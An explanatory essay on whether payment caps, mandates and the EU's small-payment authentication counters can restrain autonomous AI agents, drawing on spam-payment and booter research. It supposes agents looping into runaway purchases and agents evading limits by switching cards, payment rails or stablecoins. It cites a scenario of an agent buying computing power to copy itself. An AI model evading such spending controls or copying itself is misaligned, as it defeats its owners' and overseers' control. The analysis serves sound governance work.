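# Spending caps and payment mandates as brakes on autonomous AI agents

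## How payment limits work and what they are asked to stop

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal through many steps without a person approving each one. Card networks, payment companies and retailers have begun to open their checkouts to agents, with limits. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Payments executives cited in Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* say that bots make few consumer card purchases so far, but they expect the number to grow substantially.

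Spending limits are much older than AI agents, and they usually protect whoever pays. More recently, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025) argued that banks and card networks could serve as choke points on agents, meaning places where so much activity must pass that a limit there restrains the whole. Peter Denton works in payments operations at the Bank of England and was writing in his own name on its staff blog. If he is right, a spending cap could act as a brake on agents in general, including agents that have gone wrong. Whether that would work depends on the route a payment takes and what the cap counts.

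### The path of a card payment

Suppose an agent buys a $49 software licence from an online shop. The shop, or merchant, passes the card details to its payment provider, and a gateway may encrypt them. An institution called the acquirer connects the merchant to a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, and answers to the network for that merchant. Either the acquirer or a processor (a company that handles payment messages) sends a request to the network, which forwards it to the issuer, the institution that gave the payer the card. The issuer checks the account, the card's status and its own risk rules, and its answer comes back along much the same chain. If the issuer approves the request, it commonly puts a hold on part of the payer's balance or credit, as Silicon Canals explains.

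This exchange, the authorization, takes seconds and moves no money. The merchant typically batches its approved credit-card sales later and submits them at least once a day (Herbst-Murphy, 2013, *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*). The network then sorts the records and sends each issuer its share (clearing), and the banks pay one another (settlement).

Limits apply when a payment is authorized, and some money gets past them between authorization and clearing. The bank Cross River notes in *Authorization controls* that its rules on merchants and countries do not restrict clearing messages. Tips and fees added after authorization can push a card over its limit, according to *Issuing spending controls*, a guide from the payment company Stripe for businesses that issue cards. Marqeta, another card-issuing company, gives the example of a fuel pump, where the final charge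 may be higher than the amount the issuer first approved.

Several parties can refuse an agent's payment. The merchant can turn the agent away before any request goes out, as Amazon did in September when it blocked purchases by Meta's assistant Muse. The acquirer can refuse to carry a merchant's payments, which cuts off a seller rather than a buyer. Mastercard does not contract directly with merchants, so a shop that loses its acquirer needs another one before it can take the network's cards again. The network can also decline payments, and Visa offers to apply spend limits and blocks on an issuer's behalf. But the issuer, which holds the account and makes the final decision, enforces most of the payer's own limits. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American credit-card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents whose users give them their card details, Mint reports.

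### Pull and push

A card payment is a pull payment, meaning the merchant's side requests the money and the payer's bank releases it. The payer gives permission in advance, for instance by storing a card with the shop, and need not be present when the charge arrives, as PXP's *Push Payments* points out. In a push payment, the payer instructs a bank to send the money. Ordinary bank transfers work this way, and so do payments in stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens that the issuing company promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

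This difference determines where a limit can be applied. A card issuer can decline charges that someone else initiates, but it may have to keep declining them long after the agent has stopped, since an agent that signs up for forty subscriptions in a minute has authorized forty sets of future charges. With a bank transfer, the payer's bank can refuse to send the money. A stablecoin transfer may not involve a bank, in which case the limit has to be built into the wallet, the software that holds the payer's tokens. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), describes wallet standards that enforce spending limits and restrict whom the wallet may pay. Such a limit protects an owner from a faulty agent, but it does much less to stop an owner who wants the agent to operate unchecked, since the owner can choose a wallet without it.

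### The kinds of limit

The simplest limit is the per-transaction ceiling, which caps the size of a single payment. Mastercard's developer guide to *InControlRule Spend Controls* lists approve and decline as the two possible outcomes of such rules. A cumulative budget caps total spending over a period or over the life of a permission. A velocity check caps the number or total value of payments within a short window. Card companies often also use "velocity" for limits that cover months or a card's entire life, but the check is useful against a machine because the window is short.

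Many systems limit both the amount of money spent and the number of payments. Mastercard's *Usage Limits*, for example, covers how much a cardholder spends and how often. The distinction matters more for agents than for people. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) suggests that agents might need faster payments, of lower value and in higher volume, than existing systems were built for. Limiting the number of payments restricts a stream of tiny payments that a spending limit would hardly affect, but it also restricts an agent that has good reasons to make hundreds of them.

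Other limits restrict where and when an agent can spend. A merchant restriction confines a card to certain sellers or types of seller, or bars it from others. An expiry date sets when the permission ends. KESQ's *Virtual cards for AI agents*, a guide written by the card company Ramp, suggests an hour for a one-time purchase of office supplies and a year for a monthly software subscription. A mandate is a recorded permission from the payer that states what an agent may buy or how much it may spend, and it can contain any of these limits. The standing authority behind a direct debit is an old example, and some newer mandates carry a cryptographic signature.

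When limits overlap, the strictest one usually applies. Under Stripe's rules, a cardholder with a $100 limit whose card has a $50 limit can spend up to $50 at a time.

### An agent caught in a loop

A hypothetical agent has a $50 ceiling per payment, a $500 daily budget and a limit of 20 payments an hour. Its job is to buy a data file, but because of a bug it never registers that the purchase has succeeded, so it keeps buying the file once a second.

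If the file costs $49, each purchase is below the ceiling. Ten purchases come to $490. The eleventh would bring the total to $539, which exceeds the daily budget, so the issuer declines it. This stops the loop after ten seconds, without triggering the hourly limit.

At $0.40 a file, the agent would have to make 1,250 purchases to use up its $500 daily budget. The hourly limit blocks the twenty-first attempt, when the agent has spent $8, and then allows another 20 purchases in the next hour. Left alone for a whole day, the agent makes 480 purchases and spends $192, so it never reaches the daily budget. With these settings, the daily budget acts first only when the price is above $25 (and no higher than the $50 ceiling). At lower prices the hourly limit acts first, and below about $1.04 it is the only limit that ever acts.

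These figures assume a perfect count, but Stripe describes its spending totals as "best-effort", with a delay of up to 30 seconds. At one purchase a second, a $500 budget that lagged by the full 30 seconds would let through 39 purchases at $49, or $1,911, unless another limit caught them. An hourly limit on the number of purchases, with no lag, would stop the agent at 20 purchases and $980. Stripe's daily limits also reset at midnight UTC, so a loop that begins a minute before midnight can spend two days' budgets, $980, in a little over a minute. Cross River's *Velocity controls* mostly use rolling windows, such as the last 24 hours, which prevent this.

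A declined payment doesn't end the loop either, because the agent still has no record of the file and will try to buy it again. Card networks have rules about retries. According to Kalixa's *Visa System Integrity Fees*, Visa bars merchants from retrying after certain refusals, such as those for a stolen card or a closed account, and puts payments that the issuer "cannot approve at this time" in a separate category. These rules bind the merchant, so the agent can still try a different shop.

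If the file is free, the agent can download it once a second, 86,400 times a day, and perhaps e-mail a colleague about each download, without any request reaching an issuer. Nothing counts against the ceiling, the budget or the hourly limit, so the loop runs until the file's host, the e-mail provider or the agent's owner notices. The owner may be running up a bill for the language model behind the agent, but none of the three limits covers that bill.

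### Protecting the payer and damping a burst

In the $49 case the budget kept the loss under $500, as its owner wanted. Owners have good legal reason to want that. A legal guide on Mondaq explains that under American rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a payment counts as authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. Credit-card rules leave more room for dispute, chiefly over goods that never arrive or that the buyer does not accept. A limit set beforehand therefore often protects the owner better than a complaint afterwards, though it will still allow small unwanted purchases. Denton recalls a Washington Post journalist whose shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first, which a $50 ceiling would have allowed.

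Damping a burst of activity means slowing it before it feeds on itself and spreads, without shutting down the whole system. Suppose that 100,000 people use the same shopping agent, each with the limits above, and a bad update sends every copy into the forty-cent loop at once. No customer loses more than $8 in the first hour, but the sellers and the payment system receive two million unwanted payments. Every payer's limit has worked, and the hourly count has kept the burst from being far larger, but the limits have not prevented it.

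Davidovic and Tourpe sort the risks of agent payments partly by who bears the cost. When an agent acts on a broad instruction, the account holder may face unexpected payments. When many agents built on similar models act alike, the harm falls on payment systems that run short of liquidity and on other people whose payments fail. They count "inadequate throttling" by payment companies among the causes, and treat the resulting overload as an externality, a cost that those who cause it do not bear. They recommend emergency stops with graduated responses over abrupt shutdowns, partly because a badly designed stop could itself become a point of failure.

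Financial markets offer the nearest model for the wider aim. In a speech reported by Seers (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or halt trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A circuit breaker applies to every trader, including those still within the loss limits they use to protect themselves.

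Denton wants payment systems to do something like this for agents. He argues that financial activity is easy to measure and passes through a small number of institutions, which can observe it and shut people out, as they already do to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules. His proposals include a register of wallets that agents control and caps on the value or volume of their payments. Enforcement could be imperfect as long as it was centralised enough to cause adequate friction. Much of his argument depends on the claim that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale" in today's economy. His examples of what money lets an agent do, such as hiring people or buying computing power to copy itself, show that money helps but not how much an agent can do without it.

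### Four questions to ask of a limit

A cap can limit only activity that is visible to whoever keeps the count. The free downloads were not visible, because they involved no payment. A payment can also be visible without anyone recognising that an agent made it. Executives at several large banks told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that spotting AI bots and shutting them off is difficult to impossible. A cap on one card works regardless of who is using the card, but a cap on agents as a class needs some way to tell which payers are agents.

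Payment limits may not count an agent's spending across all its cards. Stripe carries a card's limit over to its replacements and can apply a cardholder's limit across all of that person's Stripe-issued cards, but it can't do this for cards from other companies. The terms in Visa's *Getting Started* limit one set of authorization rules to Visa-branded cards whose payments run over Visa's own network. An agent with five cards from five issuers, each with a $500 daily budget, can spend up to $2,500 a day.

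A payment limit can only prevent harm that happens after the limit is reached. With the $49 file, the harm built up purchase by purchase, so a budget could have stopped it partway. But if an agent attacks someone from a server rented with a single $5 payment, a $500 budget or a limit of 20 payments an hour would take effect far too late.

Once a card declines, the payer's money is safe, so it hardly matters to the payer whether the agent can continue elsewhere. It may matter more than anything to everyone else, because the agent can switch to another card, another payment rail (a system that moves money between accounts), or a service that charges nothing. Denton considers the most obvious alternative, cryptocurrency, and answers that regulators can still reach the exchanges where crypto is converted into ordinary money. That answer applies to an agent that eventually needs ordinary money,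 but not to one that earns stablecoins and spends them directly on computing power.

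## The spam trade and the banks that served it

In 2010, spammers sent tens of billions of e-mails a day, many of them through botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Much of this spam advertised pills, fake watches or pirated software. Filters, blacklists and website shutdowns had made the trade more elaborate but not ended it. Some sellers gave up only when they could no longer take card payments. This is the best-documented case of a payment system restraining a largely automated trade.

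### From the e-mail to the bank

By then, spammers rarely sold anything themselves. Many advertised on commission for affiliate programmes, businesses that ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the step in this process where the programmes had the fewest alternatives. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 and used automated browsers to follow a large sample of them as a customer would. By comparing the pages' content and code, they identified 45 programmes and shop brands selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or software. They excluded pornography and gambling.

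In one example, a botnet called Grum sent an e-mail about Viagra on 27 October. The link used a web address sold by a Russian registrar. The shop's pages came from a machine in Brazil and the checkout page from one in Turkey. The payment went to Azerigazbank, a bank in Azerbaijan, and the product arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

The team had to buy things to find the banks, so it attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, using a new card each time. Seventy-six passed authorization, and 56 of those settled. The cards' issuer shared its records, which contain a number identifying the seller's acquiring bank.

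The 76 purchases led to only 13 acquirers. Three of these banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam. That figure weights each programme by how much spam advertised it, so the banks' share of the money could differ. It also assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two small exceptions.

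Other parts of the chain looked concentrated too, with a single Russian registrar having sold almost 40% of the web addresses. But a new address could cost less than a dollar in bulk, and a thousand hijacked computers in Asia cost $5 to $10. A merchant account directly with a bank, by contrast, took days or weeks to set up. The researchers found that even middlemen who fronted for risky sellers wouldn't open an account in less than five days. The researchers kept buying for another four months, and although many programmes changed banks in that time, only one new bank appeared.

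Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could press the acquirers into dropping these sellers before the sellers found new banks. They proposed that American issuers, the buyers' banks, instead refuse online purchases in certain categories of goods whenever the acquirer was on a list of banks that served spam. Undercover purchases would keep the list current. Existing restrictions on American issuers paying for online gambling offered a precedent.

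### Complaints to the card networks

Brand owners pressed the acquirers with the card networks' help. When a shop sold counterfeits of a company's products, the company would buy something there and report the sale to Visa or Mastercard. The network would trace the acquirer and tell it to deal with the merchant. An acquirer that failed to act faced fines, which rose with each violation, and could eventually lose the right to open merchant accounts. In June 2011 Visa increased the fines and classed online pharmacies as high-risk. It also required acquirers that signed up new high-risk online sellers to hold $100 million in equity capital.

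*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) was written partly by researchers from the earlier study. It extended that study's purchases to cover two years, 25 pharmaceutical programmes and 15 programmes selling counterfeit software. Of 676 attempted orders, 429 succeeded. The researchers also obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account named in the complaint disappeared within 30 days.

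They then checked what happened to a programme's sales after one of its accounts went out of use:

| Next purchases from the same programme | No known complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
| Succeeded through another bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| Never succeeded again | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

Overall, programmes that received a complaint were much more likely to change banks, but hardly more likely to stop selling. The second result differed between the two trades. For software, no later purchase succeeded after 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 without. For pharmaceuticals the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so there is no sign that complaints drove pharmacies out. These numbers are small, and some purchases may have failed only because the seller had recognised the researchers.

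Being forced to change banks was still expensive. Banks that accept risky sellers commonly withhold 10% of each seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A programme that lost its account was likely to forfeit this money, which could in many cases exceed $1 million.

The software sellers suffered more because one major software maker was unusually persistent. In November 2011 it began complaining about every counterfeit-software programme it could find, and it went after each new account they opened. One programme, OEMPay, told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-speaking forum reported that all the programmes had closed, but at least two kept going. A Latvian bank that several programmes used also collapsed at about that time, so the complaints may not explain all of the disruption.

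*Priceless* has no overall figures for the sellers' revenue. It instead quotes affiliates, some of whom blamed lost sales on the precautions programmes took against undercover buyers. When the pharmacy programme RxPayouts started asking new customers for photo identification, one affiliate complained that they had stopped buying. Another forum member reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.

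### How the sellers adapted

Sellers used photo identification and other measures to keep investigators out. Fourteen pharmaceutical programmes telephoned buyers to confirm their orders. Some shops refused cards from the researchers' card issuer, so the team had to find others. A few programmes sold only to existing customers, although repeat orders made up only about 30% of sales in earlier data.

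Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, so the two software programmes that survived removed the complainant's products and went on selling counterfeits of other brands. Their banks kept them as customers. Pharmacies tried something similar by replacing Viagra with its generic equivalent, sildenafil citrate, at the risk that customers would not recognise it.

Other sellers disguised their business. Each card payment carries a code for the type of merchant, and in 2010 close to 90% of the pharmacy payments were coded correctly. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes for closer control, sellers began using codes for cosmetics or groceries. Almost half of the pharmacy payments in the study's last eight months had the wrong code, as did nearly 70% in the last two months. One software seller ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Such arrangements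 were themselves violations of the card networks' rules, so banks could close them without waiting for a brand owner to act. But false codes would have weakened the blacklist that Levchenko and colleagues had proposed for card issuers, since it relied partly on the codes.

Sellers that lost card processing also tried Western Union, electronic cheques and cash on delivery. Some software programmes tried PayPal and bitcoin, reportedly without success.

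### Why a merchant account was worth attacking

These failures help explain why the merchant account was a choke point. The trade needed money from ordinary Western shoppers, who paid by card. At one large online pharmacy whose records McCoy and others examined, cards brought in more than 95% of revenue. A seller could offer bitcoin, but customers could more easily buy from another shop that took Visa.

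Banks willing to serve the trade were also scarce, though less scarce than the first study suggested. In February 2011 DnB Nord's Latvian bank, one of the original three, closed virtually all such accounts. Programmes used Azerigazbank far less after Levchenko and colleagues named it. The sellers turned to banks in Georgia, Mauritius, China and elsewhere, and McCoy and colleagues counted 30 banks over two years. If the card networks had shut out the original three at once, the trade would have been disrupted for a few weeks and then found others. The sellers suffered because they had to find another bank again and again, losing money each time.

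The acquirers had reason to cooperate because the penalties fell on them. A bank's fees from a few pill sellers were worth little compared with its access to Visa. Under the network rules, brand owners also did not have to prove a case in Azerbaijan or Latvia, where selling the goods was not clearly illegal.

The complaints also needed a steady supply of evidence. Test purchases cost a few tens of dollars each, and brand owners had a commercial reason to keep making them. When brand owners complained only occasionally, sellers moved their accounts and kept selling. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the approach works best when complainants know about all the programmes and keep pursuing each one.

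### Attack services and counterfeit shops

Researchers later tried payment pressure on "booters", websites that knock a victim offline for a fee by flooding it with traffic. In 2014 most booters took card payments through PayPal. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes how researchers monitored 60 of them, reported their accounts to PayPal, and analysed the 23 that had been able to take PayPal payments reliably. After the reports, the average life of an account fell from about eight days to three, and the share of time that PayPal payments were unavailable rose from 20% to 63%. Seven of the 23 closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as bitcoin.

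Even so, many operators kept opening PayPal accounts and losing the money in them. *Stress Testing the Booters* infers from this that customers were reluctant to pay in other ways, which fits the experience of the software sellers. Two services avoided long interruptions by replacing accounts faster than PayPal could close them. Others hid their web addresses from PayPal or made customers request payment details manually. The study had no comparison group, and its payment figures measure the booters' ability to collect money, not the number of attacks they carried out.

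PayPal shut down booter accounts again in 2017. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), the services' revenue fell significantly and they moved to cryptocurrency. The services survived, and police forces have continued to mount operations against them.

As brand owners stepped up their complaints, sellers of counterfeit goods turned to specialists for card processing. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes these specialists as "rogue payment facilitators." They had become essential to the shops' profits, which made them a possible new target. In 2018, McCoy and a colleague again used undercover purchases to find the accounts behind counterfeit shops (Jacob, 2018, *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*).

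Replacing a merchant account may be easier now than it was in 2010. Mastercard, which has merchant-checking services to promote, says that easy payment acceptance has made it simpler for criminals to set up fake shops. If a seller can get a new account in an afternoon, a complaint process that takes weeks will do little to stop them.

### The WikiLeaks blockade

WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, depended on donations. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling payments to it in late 2010, after it began to release American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks later claimed that the blockade had reduced donations by 95%.

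The accounts of the Wau Holland Foundation, a German charity that collected money for WikiLeaks, show a fall from more than €1.3 million in 2010 to €139,400 in 2011 and almost €69,000 in 2012, according to Computerworld. But 2010 was an exceptional year, with donations of about €500,000 in December alone, according to Deseret News. About €400,000 of that came by bank transfer, in the same month that PayPal closed the foundation's account. Some of the later fall probably reflects fading public interest. Card donations resumed through a French company in July 2012, yet that year's total was about half that of 2011. The full cost of the blockade was uncertain, according to a report carried by Truthout in October 2011.

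In 2011 Finextra reported that donors could still pay WikiLeaks by bitcoin, text message, cheque, cash and some bank transfers. Bitcoin Magazine's *WikiLeaks’ Public Donation Address Receives 4000th Bitcoin* counted more than 25,000 payments to one public address over five years. Fortune reported that the bitcoin exchange Coinbase cut off the WikiLeaks shop in 2018. This gives some support to Peter Denton's argument that regulators can reach crypto through the exchanges, but WikiLeaks could still take bitcoin directly from supporters.

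WikiLeaks announced in October 2011 that it would stop publishing so that it could raise money, but it published more than two million Syrian e-mails in 2012. It had reserves, and publishing was cheap. A former staff member quoted in The Daily Beast's *Where Did WikiLeaks’ $25 Million Bitcoin Fortune Go?* put its spending in 2010, its busiest year, at €400,000. Unlike the pill sellers, who were in business to make money, WikiLeaks needed only enough to keep going, and its supporters were willing to go to some trouble to donate.

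The blockade also shows that a payment choke point can work without a court ruling. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which began collecting donations for WikiLeaks in 2012, points out that no court had found WikiLeaks guilty of breaking the law when officials pressed companies to cut it off.

### When the agent is the buyer

Spam is an encouraging precedent for controlling agents that sell things. An agent that runs a fake shop needs a way to collect money from its victims, and investigators can trace its acquiring bank by making a test purchase, as they did with spam in 2010.

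Most of the agents now getting payment limits are buyers, however, and buyers have no merchant accounts to close. If acquirers responded to the 100,000 faulty shopping agents by closing the merchants' accounts, they would punish the victims. Acquirers also have no account to close when an agent sends e-mails or attacks computers without seeking income.

The complaints did not limit what spammers spent. Botnets could send as many messages as before at almost no cost, since nobody had managed to charge for each e-mail. Spammers lost money because the shops could no longer collect from customers and pay commissions. McCoy and colleagues tracked purchases and merchant accounts but not spam volume, so they cannot say how many fewer messages went out.

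Card networks could instead act against businesses that supply harmful agents, such as a hosting company that rents out servers without vetting its customers. This would be closer to the spam case if there were few suppliers and they needed card income. But acquirers are unlikely to drop a large cloud company with many legitimate customers just because some agents misuse its servers. A small supplier could ask to be paid in stablecoins. Shoppers disliked paying for pills or software in unfamiliar ways, but that would not deter an agent with a stablecoin wallet. *Stress Testing the Booters* similarly describes payments between criminals as more resilient than payments from consumers to criminals.

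Complaints would also be too slow to stop the shopping agents, which would do their damage within hours. Complaints usually closed an account within a month, which was fast enough against a business that meant to trade for years. OEMPay's owners could see that their bank was gone and decide to close, but an agent caught in a loop doesn't decide to stop. Its spending stops only when something refuses the payments themselves.

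## Europe's rule that a run of small payments must end in a human check

European law can stop a buyer's payments much faster than complaints closed the spam sellers' accounts. A bank may let a customer make a few small electronic payments without proving who they are. After a set number of payments, or a set total, the bank must ask for proof before allowing another, unless another exemption applies. The rule exists to limit fraud, but it could also halt an agent caught in a loop, because the agent's owner would have to provide the proof.

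The requirement comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive of 2015, known as PSD2. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* contains the details and has applied since 14 September 2019. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafted it, answers questions from banks and payment companies about what it means.

### Strong customer authentication

PSD2 requires strong customer authentication when a payer accesses a payment account online, initiates an electronic payment or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. The payer must supply at least two independent proofs, drawn from something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The proofs generate a code that the bank can accept only once.

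For an online payment, the code is also tied to one amount and one payee. If an agent's owner approves a €49 software licence and the price then changes to €59, the approval no longer works. A payer can approve a batch of online payments with a single code, which is tied to the batch's total and the agreed payees. An owner could therefore approve 1,000 purchases of a ten-cent file in advance, if the owner knew who the sellers would be.

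The regulation also requires the provider to block further authentication attempts after at most five consecutive failures within a given period. The block lasts either for a while or until the customer restores access through a secure procedure. This would soon stop an agent that kept entering the wrong code, but it would also lock out the agent's owner.

### Counting payments or counting money

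Few people would put up with this procedure for every coffee, and the regulation exempts small payments within these limits:

| Type of payment | Largest single payment | Counter by total since the last check | Counter by number since the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 | Five payments |
| Remote, such as online | €30 | €100 | Five payments |

An agent that shops online falls under the remote limits.

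The provider needs only one of the two counters. The EBA told a bank that it could choose between them, but suggested settling on one at the outset because customers might otherwise find the checks confusing. In another answer, the EBA said that a provider that decides payment by payment must track both counters and ask for authentication as soon as either reaches its limit. Providers may also ask sooner if their fraud procedures call for it. Under the regulation, the customer has no say in any of this. A merchant's provider may invoke the exemption for a card payment, but the card's issuer makes the final decision, according to the EBA. The issuer is also better placed to keep the count, since it can see purchases made with the card in other shops.

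When payments are tiny, the bank's choice of what to count greatly affects how many go through before a check. Suppose an agent makes online payments of €0.10 each. If its owner's bank counts payments, five go through, totalling €0.50, and the sixth requires a check. If the bank adds up the amounts instead, 1,000 payments go through before the total reaches €100. At one payment a second, the agent can run for five seconds under the first method and nearly 17 minutes under the second.

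The gap narrows as the price rises, and eventually reverses:

| Price per payment | Unchecked payments if the bank counts to five | Unchecked payments if the bank counts to €100 |
|---|---|---|
| €0.10 | 5 (€0.50 in total) | 1,000 (€100) |
| €0.40 | 5 (€2) | 250 (€100) |
| €20 | 5 (€100) | 5 (€100) |
| €30 | 5 (€150) | 4 (€120) |

When each payment is €30, the total can pass €100 because the counter includes only earlier payments. The first three come to €90, so the bank may still let the fourth through without a check. All these figures follow the EBA's guidance that a check is due once a counter reaches its limit. The regulation's wording for remote payments is slightly looser. It exempts a payment as long as the previous ones do not "exceed" five in number or €100 in total, which, read literally, would let one more ten-cent payment through under either counter.

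The choice of counter hardly matters to a bank worried about theft, because either one keeps the unchecked loss on one card to roughly €150, but it matters a great deal to whoever processes the payments. If the 100,000 faulty shopping agents from the earlier example were buying a ten-cent file, banks that counted payments would let through 500,000 purchases before every agent needed its owner's approval. Banks that counted money would let through 100 million, though no customer would lose more than €100 in either case.

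Neither counter resets with time, unlike the hourly limit in the earlier example. Under the European exemption, a looping agent that reaches the limit can't pay again until someone authenticates, so it stays stopped while its owner sleeps. But the owner can let it resume by accident, because approving an unrelated purchase on the same card with a fingerprint resets the count to zero.

### What the counters include

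A bank whose customers had "family accounts", with several people and several cards, asked whether each person should have a separate allowance for remote payments. The EBA answered that the limits apply to the account holder, so people acting on the holder's behalf do not get separate allowances. But the bank must calculate the limits separately for each payment instrument, so two cards on one account have two counters.

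For contactless payments, the EBA says that a plastic card and its digital version on a phone have separate counters, even when both draw on the same account. The person who asked the EBA about this had argued for separate counters partly on security grounds. If the two shared a counter, an owner who authenticated on the phone would also reset the count for a stolen card, and the thief could keep making payments. The person also argued that the industry had no widely used way to track contactless payments across several devices, online and offline terminals, and different European currencies.

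In 2014, researchers at Newcastle University reported that some British contactless cards, which normally needed a PIN for payments above £20, would approve far larger sums without one if the terminal asked for a foreign currency. The limit applied to amounts in pounds, and the cards did not convert other currencies before approving a payment. The researchers tested only the cards, not the whole route to the bank, and Visa replied that its other safeguards would make such a fraud hard to complete. A spending cap on an AI agent also needs a rule for converting currencies, because without one a limit in euros means little for payments in dollars or stablecoins.

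The EBA says providers need to count only successfully initiated payments towards the limit, though they may count others. It was answering a questioner who worried that a fraudster's declined attempts would use up the real customer's allowance. The answer is sensible for fraud, but if a provider counts only those payments, an agent can keep sending a shop payments that fail without getting closer to a check.

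### Payments that no counter covers

Once a run of small payments has used up its allowance, the next one can still go through without a human check if it fits one of the regulation's other exemptions. Several of these have no limit on the number of payments.

A payer can keep a list of trusted payees with the bank. Adding a payee to the list requires strong authentication, but later payments to that payee do not, regardless of their number or size. Similarly, the payer authenticates when setting up a series of equal payments to the same payee, and the rest of the series can follow without further checks.

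The exemption for low-risk payments is more complicated. It covers online payments of up to €500, but only if the provider's own fraud rate is low enough:

| Largest payment | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

These rates are shares of the value of payments, so a provider that exempts card payments of up to €500 may lose no more than one cent to fraud for every €100. A provider that exceeds the rate for two consecutive quarters must stop using the exemption for payments in that range. It can resume after its rate has been low enough for a quarter.

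This is the only part of the regulation that ties a limit to what happens across a provider's whole business. If fraud rises among some customers, all the provider's customers may face more checks. That resembles the damping Denton wants for agents, but it responds to fraud and takes half a year to do so. A burst of unwanted purchases that ends within hours would barely affect it.

The provider must also analyse each payment in real time and may not use the exemption if it finds signs of malware, an unusual location or abnormal spending. Because the analysis compares a payment with the customer's own history, a thousand identical purchases in fifteen minutes would probably look abnormal for most people, but might not for a customer whose agent makes hundreds of tiny purchases every day. A runaway agent will therefore be harder to spot as people let their agents spend more freely.

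Payments that only the merchant initiates fall outside the requirement. Commission staff set out the conditions in an unofficial opinion that the EBA published. The payer must have given the merchant a mandate based on an agreement for goods or services, and no individual charge may depend on a specific action by the payer. Setting up the mandate online still requires strong authentication, so the payer faces one check at the beginning and perhaps none afterwards.

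An association of payment companies then asked about charges that come at irregular times or vary in amount. One of its examples was a prepaid balance that the merchant tops up from the customer's account whenever it falls below a set level. The EBA's answer did not address each example, but it accepted such charges as long as the merchant holds a mandate and the payer takes no specific action to trigger each one. An agent could spend such a balance all night on services costing a fraction of a cent, while the merchant kept refilling it. PSD2 gives the payer eight weeks to seek a refund if the mandate did not specify the amount and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, but this does not stop the agent from spending.

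### What the fraud figures can show

In December 2025 the EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank (ECB) reported €4.2 billion of payment fraud across the European Economic Area in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. The 2024 total was about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of that total and cards for €1.3 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

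The two authorities concluded that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, especially with cards. A speaker at a September webinar said that card payments with strong authentication had about half the fraud rate of those without it, according to The Paypers' *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026).

The small-payment counters do not necessarily halve fraud. Card payments without strong authentication include small payments within the counters' limits, but also recurring payments, low-risk payments, charges initiated by merchants, and purchases from sellers outside Europe, where the European requirement may not apply. Another speaker at the webinar said that card fraud was 17 times higher when the payee was outside the European Economic Area. If a larger share of payments without strong authentication goes to those payees, that alone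 could explain much of the difference in fraud.

The choice of which payments to check can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Banks tend to skip the check when a payment looks safe and require it when one looks risky, so authenticated payments could show more fraud even if every check helped. The compliance-software company Silent Eight notes in *The joint EBA ECB 2025 payment fraud report* that the EBA and ECB did find higher fraud rates among some authenticated payments.

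To isolate the effect of a counter, someone would have to compare similar small payments at banks that count the total spent and banks that count the number of payments, or follow a bank that switched. Part of the data should exist, because the regulation requires providers to record fraud and the number of payments separately for each exemption and to give the EBA the results on request, but it does not require them to record which counter they used.

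Cyprus Mail reports that card fraud often consists of repeated small payments designed to avoid detection or to exploit exemptions from the check. This suggests that a limit on each payment is not enough without a counter across payments, though it does not show which counter works better.

Fraud is an imperfect measure for agents. A faulty agent that buys the same file a thousand times with its owner's card has not stolen anything, and its purchases may never appear in fraud statistics. The figures for credit transfers are more useful as a warning, because about 70% of that fraud now comes from customers who were deceived into approving the payment, The Paypers reports. Strong authentication can confirm that the right person approved a payment, but that person may still have approved something harmful.

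### New rules in the EU and Britain

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a third directive, mainly on the supervision of payment companies, and a Payment Services Regulation (PSR) that will apply directly in every member state. Member states adopted their position on both in the Council on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Parliament's economic committee approved the rules on 1 December (Diário de Notícias, *Comissão do Parlamento Europeu aprova reembolso por burlas e levantamento de dinheiro*), but the full Parliament still had to vote. Most of the PSR will apply 21 months after it enters into force (Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), which means autumn 2028 at the earliest.

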